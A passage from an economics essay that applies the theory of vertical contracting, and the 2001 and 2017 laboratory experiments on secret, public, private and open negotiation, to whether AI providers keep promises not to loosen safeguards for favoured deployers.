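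The merged firm will sometimes supply B. Suppose a second supplier can serve B for 6 a unit. B would buy 4 units there and A would sell 10 units, with both selling at a price of 10. Since B will sell those 4 units whatever the merged firm does, the merged firm does better to supply them itself at just under 6 a unit and collect almost 24. Rey and Tirole see this as a difference between integration and exclusive dealing. An integrated supplier can serve outside firms and still favour its own, whereas a supplier with an exclusive contract can serve only one firm.

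A licensor can also favour its own unit in quality. Rey and Tirole describe the reservation systems that major US airlines built for travel agents to book seats. Smaller airlines paid a lot to be listed, and their flights appeared in poor positions on the screen. An AI provider that competes with its own deployers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, could similarly give its own product fewer filters, and it could probably defend each difference on safety grounds.

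Outside customers may leave a supplier that they expect to favour its own business. Rey and Tirole use this to explain why AT&T split off its equipment business in 1995. The regional telephone companies bought much of that equipment and were about to compete with AT&T in telephone service, so they might have turned to other manufacturers for fear of such treatment. A supplier can also try to reassure outsiders without splitting off a business. Nokia put the software that it licensed to rival phone makers into a division walled off from its own phone business. For an AI provider, the equivalent would be a rule that its own products run under the same safeguards as its deployers' products, with someone outside the product team checking compliance.

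Owning one deployer isn't enough when another provider has an equally good model, because A can go there for looser terms. Chen and Riordan study a market with two equally efficient suppliers, where integration and exclusive dealing restore monopoly profits only in combination. In their simplest case, customers will pay *V* for a product that costs the downstream firms *C* to make, apart from the input. Competition would push the retail price down to *C*. The merged firm instead signs the independent firm to an exclusive contract at an input price of *V* − *C*, so that neither of them sells below *V*. The independent firm asks for little in return, since competition would have left it almost nothing. A provider might likewise pay A to build only on its model, so that A couldn't get looser safeguards elsewhere. Chen and Riordan call the outcome a cartel, and a competition authority might well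 see the provider's contract with A the same way.

### Resale prices and royalties

O'Brien and Shaffer proposed *resale price maintenance* for retailers that compete on price, in which the manufacturer sets the retail price or a ceiling on it. The remedy works by removing the retailers' margin. Suppose joint profit is highest at a price of 12. The manufacturer charges retailers 12 a unit and forbids them to sell for more, so it receives all the profit on B's sales. If it helped A to cut its price, it would bear the full loss from B's lost sales, so it has no reason to help. Rey and Vergé confirm the result for buyers with wary beliefs when demand is linear. The remedy fails if retailers order their stock in advance, because the manufacturer has then been paid for B's units and loses nothing if B can't sell them. A promise to buy back unsold stock could restore the effect.

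This remedy has no direct counterpart for safeguards. A provider could fix the prices deployers charge, but deployers would still win customers from one another by loosening their safeguards. It could fix the safeguards instead, but a strict licence already does that, and the provider is the one tempted to relax it. The idea that the supplier should own the profit its side deals would destroy still applies.

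A *royalty*, which gives the provider a share of each deployer's earnings, does this in part. Let the royalty be a fraction *r* of net earnings, with a fixed fee to collect the rest. When the provider loosens A's licence, it and A together still gain 13, but the provider now loses *r* × 37 in royalties from B. The gain from the deal is

13 − 37*r*,

which is zero when *r* is about 0.35. At a royalty of 20% the provider and A still gain 5.60 from the deal. At 40% they lose 1.80, and the promise holds. The provider gives up no revenue. From each strict deployer it collects 24 in royalties and up to 36 in fees, which is 60 as before.

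The royalty must rise with the number of deployers. In the earlier notation, a loose licence takes *s* from rivals and causes a loss *h*, shared equally by *n* deployers. The provider and the favoured deployer gain *g* = *s* − *h*/*n*, the others lose *g* + *h*, and the royalty must be at least *g*/(*g* + *h*). With *s* at 25 and *h* at 24, as in the example, the threshold rises from 35% with two deployers to 49% with twelve. If the provider takes half of the deployers' earnings, they may have little reason to improve their products.

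Secret bargaining may also push the royalty down. In the model with quantities, the supplier can get each buyer to sell 6 units by charging 6 a unit plus a fee of 36. But it can then gain 9 by secretly replacing A's unit price with a larger fee, since A will order 9 units instead of 6. Rey and Vergé show that with passive beliefs and competition in quantities, this temptation drives the unit price down to cost. The supplier then earns only a fixed fee and has no stake in how much its buyers earn.

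A royalty on net earnings is more likely to last than a unit price, because the quantity that maximises A's earnings also maximises the 65% that A keeps. But it still discourages effort that doesn't appear in the accounts. Suppose A's founders could add 14 to earnings through extra work that they would do for no less than 10. They would do it if they kept the whole 14, but not if they kept only 9.10. The founders and the provider would therefore both gain by replacing the royalty with a larger fixed fee. A cautious deployer might still refuse, because the royalty on A's earnings is what makes the provider unwilling to loosen B's licence, and A would lose that protection.

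Uncertain demand gives deployers another reason to keep royalties. Lømo (2015), in *Risk sharing mitigates opportunism in vertical contracting*, adds unpredictable demand and risk-averse retailers to the usual model of secret deals. These retailers won't pay a large fixed fee upfront for sales that may never come, so the manufacturer keeps the unit price above cost and takes on some of the risk. Retailers then order less than they would under ordinary secret contracts. When they compete closely, the manufacturer earns more than it would if they didn't mind risk. A small start-up that builds on a frontier model probably resembles these retailers. A large bank or software company can afford a fixed fee and is also the sort of customer most able to bargain for looser terms.

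A nondiscrimination clause could protect the royalty itself. DeGraba's result covers royalties on sales, so if each deployer can claim the lowest rate any other deployer pays, a secret cut for one becomes expensive for the licensor. This again depends on the other deployers finding out about the cut.

### Repeated dealing and reputation

Even without a contract or a change of ownership, the provider may keep its promise because it wants to go on selling licences. Rey and Tirole list reputation among the ways a supplier can recover its monopoly profit.

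Suppose deployers pay 60 each for strict licences as long as they have never caught the provider cheating, and expect loose licences for ever after they do. A provider that keeps its promise collects 120 every year. One that secretly loosens both licences collects 146 this year and, if the deployers find out by the end of it, 72 a year from then on. It gains 26 once and loses 48 every later year. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of money received next year. The promise holds if

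26 ≤ 48 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

or *δ* of at least 0.35. Few firms are impatient enough to fail that test. At a more ordinary *δ* of 0.9, the future fees at stake are worth 432, over sixteen times the gain from cheating.

Reputation is a weaker deterrent if cheating can go unnoticed. If the deployers have a probability *p* of discovering it in any year, the condition becomes 26 × (1 − *δ*) ≤ 48 × *δ* × *p*. With *δ* at 0.9, a chance of discovery of about 6% each year is enough. The deployers have some evidence in their own accounts, since a firm that paid 73 and earned 36 will suspect something, but this evidence is inconclusive because a product can lose customers for many reasons.

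The provider also has to expect to stay in business long enough for future fees to matter. It should discount next year's fees by the chance that a better model will have taken its customers by then. If there is an even chance each year that a rival displaces it for good, the effective *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises from 6% to about 66%. If the chance of displacement is 70%, the provider will cheat even when discovery is certain. A provider close to running out of money has a similar incentive to cheat.

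A single very large deal can also be worth more than the provider would lose in later years by breaking its promise. With *δ* at 0.9, a provider that stands to lose 48 a year will break its promise for any one-time payment above 432. Reputation therefore protects better against many small exceptions than against one for a customer whose contract is worth more than those losses.

In Do and Miklós-Thal's model, some opportunism remains between similar buyers even when the firms are extremely patient. This does not contradict the argument above, because they assume that each new offer depends only on how much the supplier currently sells to the other buyer. Nobody can punish the supplier for having broken a promise years ago, so it never risks a permanent loss of trust. Do and Miklós-Thal make this assumption partly because games in which firms can respond to the distant past have too many possible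 outcomes, including ones in which nobody ever trusts the supplier.

Deployers must also agree on what counts as a breach. Providers openly reserve the right to make justified exceptions, so deployers may disagree about whether a rival's looser terms are a breach or an approved exception. McAfee and Schwartz suggest that the need to reassure buyers could explain why franchise contracts are so uniform and change so little over time. If every franchisee has the same contract, any departure from it is easy to recognise. An AI provider could likewise give all its deployers the same licence, but it would then have to either refuse looser terms to a security firm with a legitimate need for them, or publish the exception and the reasons for it.

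The deployers' threat to stop trusting the provider must also be believable. In the example, carrying it out costs them nothing, because the provider takes all their earnings whether licences are strict or loose. Deployers that keep a share of the profit are worse off after trust breaks down, and would gain if everyone agreed to start again. A provider that expects them to forgive it has less to lose by cheating.

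## The 2001 experiment on secret and public contracts

Whether a supplier keeps its promise in secret deals depends on what buyers believe about their rivals' offers, and theory alone doesn't determine those beliefs. *Vertical foreclosure in experimental markets* (Martin, Normann and Snyder, 2001) tested the theory in a laboratory with 99 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin. The students traded an imaginary good for up to an hour and earned about 12 dollars each.

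### The market and the four treatments

Each market had one supplier and two buyers. The supplier offered each buyer a number of units for a single total payment, and the buyer could only accept or refuse. A computer then sold everything the buyers had accepted. Production cost nothing, and all the subjects had the price list.

| Total units sold | Price per unit | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|
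| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 18 | 72 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

Joint profit peaks at 100, when each buyer sells one unit. But if B has one unit, A earns 60 in revenue from two units and 50 from one, so the supplier and A together gain 10 by secretly agreeing on a second unit. That is a fifth of what A would otherwise pay, about the same proportion as the 13 on top of 60 in the licensing example. Under passive beliefs, the undercutting stops at two units each, because a third unit would cut A's revenue from 36 to 15. The theory therefore predicts a total of four units and a joint profit of 72 when offers are secret.

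Martin and colleagues ran this market in four ways. In the basic treatment, offers were secret and the computer reshuffled the groups every period, so no two people shared a market more than twice. A second treatment also used secret offers but kept the same groups throughout. In the treatment with public offers, the groups changed, but each buyer saw both offers before answering. Under integration, one subject played both the supplier and one of the buyers. This subject made an offer to the other buyer, saw the answer, and then chose their own quantity to sell.

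Each treatment had three sessions, with three markets running at once for ten periods. The averages below cover the last five periods, after subjects had time to learn the game, for a total of 45 markets per treatment. In the integration treatment, the supplier's profit includes what it earned as a seller.

| Treatment | Units offered | Units sold | Industry profit | Supplier's profit | Independent buyers' profit | Markets with no refusal |
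|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, changing partners | 3.44 | 2.47 | 69.9 | 53.0 | 16.9 | 56% |
| Secret, fixed partners | 2.91 | 2.38 | 75.4 | 47.9 | 27.5 | 67% |
| Public | 2.31 | 1.71 | 86.0 | 56.6 | 29.4 | 60% |
| Integration | 2.98 | 2.20 | 94.3 | 90.4 | 3.9 | 40% |

Under secrecy, buyers refused so many offers that the number of units sold was close to the ideal of two. In the markets with changing partners where nobody refused, buyers sold 3.44 units on average and industry profit was 75.8, close to the predicted 72. The most common total offer was four units, as predicted. With public offers, suppliers offered exactly two units in 80% of markets, and industry profit reached 99.6 when nobody refused.

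Compared with secret offers with changing partners, public offers raised average industry profit by 16 points and integration raised it by 24. Both differences are statistically significant. But suppliers also offered only two units in about 29% of the secret markets, although the theory with passive beliefs predicts that they would offer more. Moellers, Normann and Snyder (2017) reran the secret treatment with changing partners in *Communication in vertical markets*. Suppliers again offered a total much closer to the secret-deal prediction than to the quantity that maximises joint profit.

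### Who kept the profit

Public offers helped the industry as a whole much more than the supplier, and the buyers kept most of the gain. The supplier's profit was less than 4 points higher than under secrecy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The theory assumes that a buyer accepts any offer that doesn't leave it worse off. People in experiments often refuse offers they consider unfair, even when refusing costs them money, and suppliers seem to have allowed for this. In 13 of the public markets, the supplier offered two units to one buyer and nothing to the other, which left 100 to divide. Suppliers asked for 78 on average and never for more than 90. In another 23 markets, they offered each buyer one unit worth 50 and asked for 36 on average. Buyers accepted 83% of those offers. Asking for 45 was the most common choice and the most profitable once refusals were counted, so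 some suppliers asked for less than they could have got.

An integrated supplier can earn 100 without the other buyer by selling two units itself, and it earned the full 100 in 62% of markets. Most of the refusals under integration didn't reduce its profit, because about four-fifths of its offers were so expensive that a sensible buyer would turn them down.

The integrated firm also had good reason not to supply the other buyer. Once that buyer had taken one unit, the firm would earn more by selling two units of its own than by selling one, and the price would fall to 30. A buyer that foresaw this would pay at most 30, which would leave the firm with no more than 90. The buyer couldn't trust the firm to hold back its own sales, and an outside deployer would have the same problem with a provider that owned its rival.

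Martin and colleagues found that the *Shapley value* predicted the division of profit better than the theory did. The Shapley value is the amount a player adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. For a separate supplier, this is two-thirds of the profit. Separate suppliers received 66% when offers were public and 76% when offers were secret and partners changed. An integrated supplier should receive all of the profit, and integrated suppliers received 96%.

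If AI deployers bargain as these buyers did, a provider that disclosed its licences would increase the joint profit but keep little of the increase. Deployers would then have more reason than the provider to press for disclosure, and the provider might prefer to buy a deployer.

An independent deployer might respond to such a purchase by investing less in products built on that provider's model. Allain, Chambolle and colleagues (2021) tested a similar response in *Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up*, with 270 students and employees at the École Polytechnique in Paris. In a *hold-up*, one firm invests and its trading partner then takes much of the return. In the experiment, an independent buyer decided whether to invest and then chose between two suppliers, which each offered it a share of the revenue. Investing was profitable only if the buyer's share was above 70%.

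The experiment had three versions. In the baseline, competition between the two suppliers was expected to push the buyer's share up to 90%. In the commitment version, the first supplier could pay 5 to bind itself in advance to offering only 50%, so the second could win the buyer with 55%. In the sabotage version, the first supplier could pay 5 to degrade its input after the buyer had chosen it. Neither option was worth using unless the first supplier owned the buyer's competitor.

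While the firms were separate, buyers invested in 82% to 92% of cases. Under integration, they invested in 90% of cases in the baseline, 52% with the sabotage option and 32% with the commitment option. Suppliers' use of the commitment option rose from 8% to 72%, and suppliers chosen by the buyer used sabotage in 78% of cases, up from 10%. All participants played the periods with separate firms first, so habit or fatigue might have affected the later results, but investment in the baseline didn't fall. Being able to make a binding commitment hurt the independent buyer here, because the supplier used it to weaken competition for the buyer's business.

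### Fixed partners and visible records

Keeping the same groups together made little difference in the 2001 experiment. Suppliers offered about half a unit less and industry profit was 5.5 points higher than with changing partners, but neither difference was statistically significant. Cheating was easy to detect, since each buyer learned its own profit after every period and could usually work out how many units its rival had sold. But everyone knew the game would end after ten periods, so the supplier had little future business to protect towards the end.

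Martin and colleagues found little evidence that a limited number of repetitions lets a supplier build a reputation. But the test had only nine fixed groups, and the standard error of the difference in industry profit was 6.6 points, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as that of public offers.

A visible record had a clearer effect in a later experiment. *Reputation and Foreclosure with Vertical Integration* (Möllers, 2016) studied 136 subjects in a market with two suppliers, one of which owned a downstream firm. The integrated supplier would benefit if it stopped selling to its downstream competitor, because the other supplier could then charge that competitor a monopoly price. But in any single period, the integrated supplier could earn more by undercutting the other supplier. The experiment built on the design of *Vertical Mergers, Foreclosure and Raising Rivals' Costs* (Normann,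 2010), which found evidence that integrated suppliers restrict supply even when they have no way to commit.

Subjects met a randomly chosen opponent each period, and the game continued after each period with 90% probability. When opponents couldn't see past prices, the integrated supplier withdrew from the market in 18% of cases. When opponents could see all of its past prices, it withdrew in 49%. The share of markets in which it withdrew and the other supplier charged the monopoly price rose from 1% to 26%.

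In another treatment, subjects chose whether to show their record. Integrated suppliers that showed it withdrew in about 61% of cases, and those that hid it in about 6%. Some of that gap probably reflects who chose to show their record, so the comparison between 18% and 49% is better evidence of a record's effect. More than half of the integrated suppliers chose to hide their record in each of the four rounds. Some subjects said afterwards that they had withdrawn for several periods to gain trust and then surprised their opponent with a price cut.

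A new deployer would similarly want to see how a provider had treated earlier customers. In the experiment, the computer showed the whole price history, so the supplier couldn't leave anything out. A provider's past exceptions are mostly in confidential contracts, so a list it compiled itself would be less convincing unless someone else could check it.

### What the buyers believed

A buyer's response to an offer of one unit for between 30 and 50 helps show which beliefs it holds. With passive beliefs, a buyer that expects its rival to have two units, as in the secret-deal prediction, forecasts a price of 30 and refuses. With symmetric beliefs, it assumes its rival was also offered one unit, forecasts a price of at least 50, and accepts.

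In the last five periods with secret offers and changing partners, buyers received 27 such offers and accepted two-thirds of them. Martin and colleagues suggest that some buyers held passive beliefs and others symmetric ones. The buyers' questionnaire answers support this. One buyer had found that the other retailer usually got a roughly similar offer, while another accepted only offers that would still be profitable if the other retailer bought two units.

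The refusals are weaker evidence of passive beliefs than they seem. Even when offers were public and buyers didn't have to guess what the rival was offered, they accepted only 77% of comparable offers, which isn't significantly different from the two-thirds they accepted when offers were secret. Some buyers may have thought the supplier was asking for too much. It was also fairly reasonable for buyers to assume equal treatment, since the rival was offered the same number of units in 81% of the 27 cases, although the payment was also the same in only 37%.

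Martin and colleagues then built a model in which a fraction *s* of buyers hold symmetric beliefs and the rest hold passive ones. The supplier knows *s* but can't tell which kind of buyer it faces. Suppose everyone expects one unit each for 50, and the supplier secretly offers a buyer two units for 60. A passive buyer accepts, because it expects to sell them at 30 each. A buyer with symmetric beliefs thinks that its rival has two units as well, expects to take in only 36, and refuses. The supplier therefore gains nothing by cheating if

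60 × (1 − *s*) ≤ 50,

or *s* is at least 1/6. A fairly small share of suspicious buyers is enough to make the promise credible.

When *s* is below 1/6, the model predicts that the supplier offers each buyer two units and asks for more than the 36 that the units would sell for if both buyers accepted. The high price is worth paying because the other buyer sometimes refuses, and a buyer who accepts alone sells its two units for 100. If *s* is 0.1, the supplier asks for 42.40 and each buyer accepts 90% of the time. The supplier then earns about 76 on average, compared with 72 if all buyers held passive beliefs. Refusals keep units off the market, so they partly replace the promise.

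Buyers who refuse offers they consider unfair can help the supplier in the same way. Suppose a fifth of buyers refuse any deal that gives the supplier a share of the profit, and the rest hold passive beliefs. The supplier can then charge the rest 48.80 for two units and expect to earn 78.

The model explains why suppliers asked for so much and buyers refused so often, but it doesn't fit the data closely. In the two secret treatments, 38 of the 180 offers in the last five periods were for two units at more than 36. Buyers accepted 72% of them, while the model predicts at least 83%. It also doesn't easily explain why four units was the most common total offer under secrecy with changing partners. If around half the buyers held symmetric beliefs, suppliers could have offered two units in total and earned 100. However, the model has several possible outcomes, and this is only the best one for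 the supplier.

The same calculation for the licensing example gives a threshold of about 18%. A passive deployer would pay 73 for an unexpected loose licence, while one with symmetric beliefs would refuse it. If *s* is the share of deployers with symmetric beliefs, the provider keeps its promise when 73 × (1 − *s*) is no more than 60. This assumes that the provider permanently loses any deployer that refuses its offer. If it can return with a strict licence at 60, or can tell in advance which deployers are passive, a few deployers with symmetric beliefs won't deter it from breaking its promise.

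### From traded units to AI licences

The main advantage of the laboratory is that researchers can change one condition and leave everything else the same. The 2001 comparison between secret and public offers with changing partners is therefore good evidence that secrecy itself can lead a supplier to undercut its own restrictions. Allain and colleagues add that the contract terms needed to test these theories outside a laboratory are business secrets. They also cite research in which students and professionals behaved much alike in experiments. If firms care less about fairness than students do, they should follow the theory more closely.

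The results are harder to apply to safeguards. The subjects had a table showing exactly how much an extra unit would lower the price, and the loss came in the same period. Nobody has a comparable table for the effects of switching off a filter, and the damage may appear months later or never. A provider may therefore underestimate how much an exception harms its other customers.

The experiment also made it easier for public contracts to work. Each offer was final, so the supplier couldn't renegotiate as it does in Do and Miklós-Thal's model, and there were never more than two buyers. No one in the experiment represented the people a loose licence might harm, so the results can't show whether concern for them would restrain a provider.

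The subjects could communicate only by making and answering offers. Moellers and colleagues point out that firms in a supply chain normally talk to one another, and that a supplier might use such talks to reassure its buyers or to arrange a secret deal with one of them.

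## The 2017 experiment on private and open negotiation

Moellers and colleagues tested whether talking helps a supplier keep or break its promise. They used the 2001 market with secret offers and let the subjects exchange typed messages before the supplier made its offers.

The messages were *cheap talk*, meaning that they were free to send and nobody could enforce a promise made in them, so in theory they could have changed nothing. They could still matter because many people dislike lying, even when it would earn them more, and because buyers could now ask what the supplier would offer their rival instead of guessing. But private talks also made side deals easier to plan.

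In an earlier working-paper version, Moellers and colleagues point out that this kind of promise is unusual. In a standard trust experiment, the first mover has to trust the second, for example to return some money. In this experiment, the buyer moves second and has to trust the supplier, whose promise concerns an offer it is making to someone else at the same time. A deployer is in the same position when a provider reassures it about a competitor's licence.

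### Four ways to talk

The experiment ran in 16 sessions at the University of Düsseldorf between November 2013 and February 2015. The 285 subjects earned about 14 euros each. Each session had five to seven simultaneous markets and lasted 15 rounds. Subjects kept the same role throughout, but the computer reshuffled the groups before every round. The experiment reused the price list from 2001, under which joint profit was 100 at the ideal two units and 72 at the four units predicted for secret deals.

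Four sessions had no chat. Another four had *bilateral negotiation*, in which the supplier talked to each buyer in a separate window and neither buyer could see the other's conversation. Four had *multilateral negotiation*, in which all three shared one window and could not send private messages. In the last four, subjects had both kinds of window and chose one for each message. The talks lasted 60 or 90 seconds.

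The offers stayed secret even after an open conversation. A supplier could promise one unit to each buyer in front of both, then offer two units to one of them. Open talks therefore revealed less than the public contracts in the 2001 experiment, which let buyers see the actual offers. After each round, a buyer learned only its own profit.

The instructions, which Möllers, Normann and Snyder (2015) reproduce in *Online Appendix B*, explained the price list with an example. In it, one retailer gets two units and the other gets one, and the retailer with one unit loses money because it paid 35 for a unit that sells for 30. All subjects therefore read about a case of overselling before they began. This can't explain the differences between treatments, but it may have made buyers more suspicious in all of them.

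### The gain from talking and who received it

| Talks before the offers | Units offered | Units sold | Offers accepted | Industry profit | Supplier's profit | Buyers' profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68 | 2.47 | 70% | 68.3 | 45.3 | 23.0 | 39.7 |
| Private | 2.98 | 2.49 | 85% | 82.5 | 51.1 | 31.4 | 34.1 |
| Choice of both | 2.55 | 2.20 | 89% | 87.4 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 22.6 |
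| Open | 2.41 | 2.05 | 89% | 89.5 | 42.5 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Private talks closed about 40% of the gap between the number of units suppliers offered without talks and the ideal of two. Open talks closed about three-quarters of it. Suppliers offered exactly two units in 30% of markets without talks, 48% with private talks, 71% with a choice and 79% with open talks. Since buyers refused some offers, they sold exactly two units in 73% of the markets with open talks. (The article's text says 81%, but its table of results gives these lower figures.)

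The effects grew with practice. In the last ten rounds, suppliers offered 2.18 units on average after open talks, and industry profit was 92.4. Without talks they still offered 3.62 units. This suggests that the benefit of talking wasn't just due to its novelty.

Industry profit was 14 points higher with private talks than with none, though buyers sold almost the same number of units. Average sales hide how much the markets varied. A market that sells four units in one round and none in the next averages two units but earns only 36 a round. With private talks, fewer markets sold too many units and fewer sold too few. Buyers also refused fewer offers, partly because suppliers asked for less. For a single unit, suppliers asked for an average of 33.3 without talks, 26.9 after private talks and 23.7 after open ones.

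Private talks didn't lead suppliers to treat buyers more equally. Suppliers offered both buyers the same quantity at the same price in 55% of markets without talks, 39% with private talks, and 76% with open talks. A deployer therefore shouldn't conclude from a reassuring private conversation with its provider that its competitors have the same terms.

The supplier earned most with private talks and least with open ones, and the difference of 8.6 is statistically significant. The evidence that the supplier did better with private talks than with no talks is weaker. Moellers and colleagues mark that difference, 5.8, as significant at the 5% level, but with the standard error they report, it would be significant only at the 10% level. The buyers' combined profit was twice as high with open talks as with no talks.

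The results without chat were very close to the 2001 results. Over all rounds, suppliers offered 3.68 units in Düsseldorf and 3.64 in Berlin, and industry profit was 68.3 and 68.2. But Normann and Snyder worked on both experiments, and there appears to be no published replication of the treatments with chat, each of which had only four sessions.

### Nash-in-Nash bargaining

Moellers and colleagues hadn't expected talks to change how the firms divided the profit, and they later built a model to explain why they did. The model uses *Nash-in-Nash bargaining*, which Horn and Wolinsky proposed in 1988 and economists now widely use to study suppliers that negotiate with several buyers. The name refers to two ideas of the mathematician John Nash. His theory of bargaining says that two parties will choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains. If they are equally powerful and care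 only about money, each gets half the gain. His theory of equilibrium provides the assumption that each pair takes the other pairs' deals as given.

Suppose each buyer will get one unit, which sells for 50. In private talks, the supplier and A assume that B's deal will go through, so they have 50 to divide. If *T* is A's payment, they choose it to maximise

*T* × (50 − *T*),

which is highest when *T* is 25. The supplier reaches the same deal with B and earns 50 in total, while each buyer earns 25.

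In open talks, all three take part in one negotiation. The supplier receives *T* from each buyer, so they maximise

2*T* × (50 − *T*) × (50 − *T*),

which is highest when *T* is about 16.7. All three then earn 33.3. The supplier does worse because it gets a third of the whole profit, whereas in private it got half of what it was dividing with each buyer. With no talks, the supplier makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and could in theory charge 50 for each unit.

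The supplier and a buyer may have unequal bargaining power. If *α* is the supplier's power against one buyer, on a scale from 0 to 1, the payment is 50*α* in private talks and 50*α*/(2 − *α*) in open talks. The payment is lower in open talks unless the supplier has all the power. Moellers and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.60 from offers of one unit. They also tested a version that splits each gain according to the Shapley value.

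| Payment for one unit | Private talks | Open talks |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-in-Nash, equal power | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Nash-in-Nash, power estimated from the data | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Shapley version, equal power | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Shapley version, power estimated from the data | 19.7 | 28.2 |
| Average offer in the experiment | 26.9 | 23.7 |

The Shapley version predicts that the supplier will charge more in open talks. If B walks out of an open negotiation, A and the supplier see it and can divide 60 instead of 50, because a single unit sells for more. The supplier therefore loses less if B leaves. But suppliers charged less in open talks, as Nash-in-Nash predicts. This is a little surprising, since the Shapley value predicted the division of profit well in the 2001 experiment, where buyers couldn't talk.

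Nash-in-Nash correctly predicts a lower payment in open talks than in private ones but overstates the difference. With the estimated bargaining power, it predicts a drop of 8.6, while the actual drop was 3.2. The prediction also depends on how the model treats bargaining power when a second buyer joins the talks. The version above assumes that each buyer adds its own power. If the supplier's power stayed the same relative to the buyers as a group, the model would predict equal payments in private and open talks. The researchers chose the version that fits their data, so the data aren't an independent test of it.

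A more important limit is that the model assumes the restraint, because each buyer gets one unit by assumption and the model explains only how the firms divide the money. If the supplier and A could also bargain over quantity, taking B's single unit as given, they would choose two units for A, which would bring in 60 instead of 50, and the commitment problem would return. In the licensing example, the provider and one deployer gain 13 from a loose licence whichever licence the other deployer has, so Nash-in-Nash bargaining over the licence terms would lead to two loose licences. The restraint that followed private talks in the laboratory must have come from something outside the model, such as the subjects' reluctance to break a promise.

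### Promises in the chat records

To test whether the messages were informative, Moellers and colleagues paid two outside readers to guess the supplier's offers from a sample of the conversations. In the sessions with private talks, more than 80% of the guesses about quantity and nearly two-thirds of the guesses about the payment were correct. The payment could be any whole number from 0 to 120. Fewer than 12% of the guesses came from conversations that led both readers to expect the same wrong quantity.

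Suppliers therefore usually offered a buyer what they had led it to expect. The readers' guesses don't directly measure whether suppliers told one buyer the truth about the offer to the other. Similarly, a deployer can usually check only what the provider said about the deployer's own contract.

Buyers often refused offers that departed from the conversation. When the quantity and the payment both matched what the readers had expected, buyers accepted 92% of offers after private talks and all of them after open talks. When neither matched, they accepted 58% after private talks and 42% after open talks. The last two figures are rough because only 50 offers in the three treatments with chat differed in both respects.

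Such refusals make it harder for a supplier to break its promise. To oversell, it needs a buyer willing to take more than its share, and a buyer that has just heard everyone agree on one unit each may turn down two. But B has no reason to refuse an offer it expected, so it depends on A to turn down the extra unit. A deployer would likewise depend on its competitor to refuse a looser licence, and in the licensing example that competitor would lose up to 13 by refusing.

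Moellers and colleagues also compared the wording of private conversations that led to one unit for each buyer (restrained markets) with those that led to two (unrestrained markets). The word that most distinguished suppliers' messages in the restrained markets was *ihr*, the German plural "you". Suppliers wrote it in a window that only one buyer could read, apparently to show that the other buyer was getting the same deal. "Both", "price" and "guaranteed" were also more common in these messages.

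In the markets with two units each, the suppliers' messages contained words such as "we", "50:50" and "nothing". These words suggest an offer to sell to only one buyer and split the profit equally, leaving the other buyer with nothing. If the supplier kept its word, the buyer would pay 50 for two units, sell them for 100 and earn 50. But some suppliers made the same offer to both buyers. If both accepted, the supplier collected 100, and each buyer paid 50 for units it resold for 36.

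Buyers proposed exclusive deals too. Some suppliers agreed and then sold the other buyer a unit, so three units reached the market. A buyer that had paid 50 for two units would earn 10 instead of 50. The usual theory, which assumes passive beliefs, doesn't predict this kind of failure. Buyers seem to have accepted extra units because the supplier had falsely promised that the rival would get nothing.

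An AI provider could make the same false promise about safeguards by telling each of two deployers that it will turn off a filter for that deployer alone. Each would pay for an advantage it didn't have. A deployer that pays extra for a private exemption is relying on the provider to refuse its competitors the same one, even though the provider has just shown that it is willing to make exceptions.

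When subjects could choose between private and open windows, someone used a private window in 58% of rounds and the open window in 95%. Buyers started the private conversations far more often than suppliers. In rounds with a private message, suppliers offered about 0.6 more units and their share of the profit was 16 percentage points higher. The private messages may not have caused this, because a supplier that already planned to oversell may have been more likely to use them. But the pattern resembles a prisoner's dilemma among the buyers, who started conversations that tended to end with less profit for buyers as a group. Even so, average results with both options available were close to those for open talks, so the option of talking privately didn't eliminate suppliers' restraint.

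### Other experiments on separate and joint bargaining

Several other experiments support the finding that a powerful party earns less when the others can bargain with it together. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players bargained with a third either separately or as a joint venture. The third player earned less when the two bargained jointly, but unlike in the Düsseldorf experiment, the two players' own earnings did not change significantly.

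Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, gave three players five minutes to divide a sum by chat. One "big" player was indispensable, and the other two were interchangeable. Many groups divided the money equally. The big player earned more when it could create more value with only one partner, but it received a high payoff only by excluding the other small player. Even small players who added nothing to the total got about a fifth of it on average. Lu and Stancsics also cite a 1977 experiment by Murnighan and Roth in which a monopolist earned less when the players could communicate more.

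With equal bargaining power, Nash-in-Nash predicts a three-way equal split in open talks. People who care about fairness might agree on the same split, so fairness could explain the results in Düsseldorf about as well as Nash-in-Nash does. A provider with better outside options than its deployers would probably keep more of the profit.

Open talks in the 2017 experiment let buyers both watch the supplier's other conversation and join it. *Fairness and Transparency in One-to-Many Bargaining with Complementarity* tested only the effect of watching. One buyer needed an item from each of two sellers, and the sellers either saw the details of each other's negotiation or learned only whether it was taking place and whether it had produced a deal. The extra information didn't change how much the sellers cared about fairness, and the buyer completed both purchases in 40% to 45% of games either way.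 Watching may matter more when one deal can harm the other party, as it can among competing deployers. In the 2001 experiment, seeing the rival's offer increased industry profit even without any talk.

In *When Talking Doesn't Help*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2023) found that communication didn't make a competitive market more efficient. Some parties ended up with much less than others and tended to respond in ways that reduced the total gain. A deployer might react similarly if it believes a provider has favoured its larger competitors.

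### Who would convene open talks

AI licensing is mostly bilateral, and the experiment suggests that private talks between a provider and each deployer would reduce the commitment problem without solving it. Open talks would increase joint profit further, but the provider would have little reason to arrange them. In the laboratory, switching from private to open talks raised industry profit by 7 points but lowered the supplier's by 8.6.

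The licensing example shows how strong this reluctance could be. Suppose all parties are equally powerful, nobody earns anything without a deal, and open talks always lead to strict licences. The provider would then get a third of 120, or 40. In private talks it would get half of the joint profit, so 60 with strict licences and 36 with loose ones. It would prefer private talks if they led to strict licences more than one time in six.

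The deployers would gain from open talks, so they might ask for them. The buyers in Düsseldorf gained almost 16 points from the switch to open talks and could have paid the supplier 8.6 points to agree to it, leaving them about 7 ahead. But the supplier would want that payment settled beforehand, because once all three were talking, the buyers could bargain the payment down.

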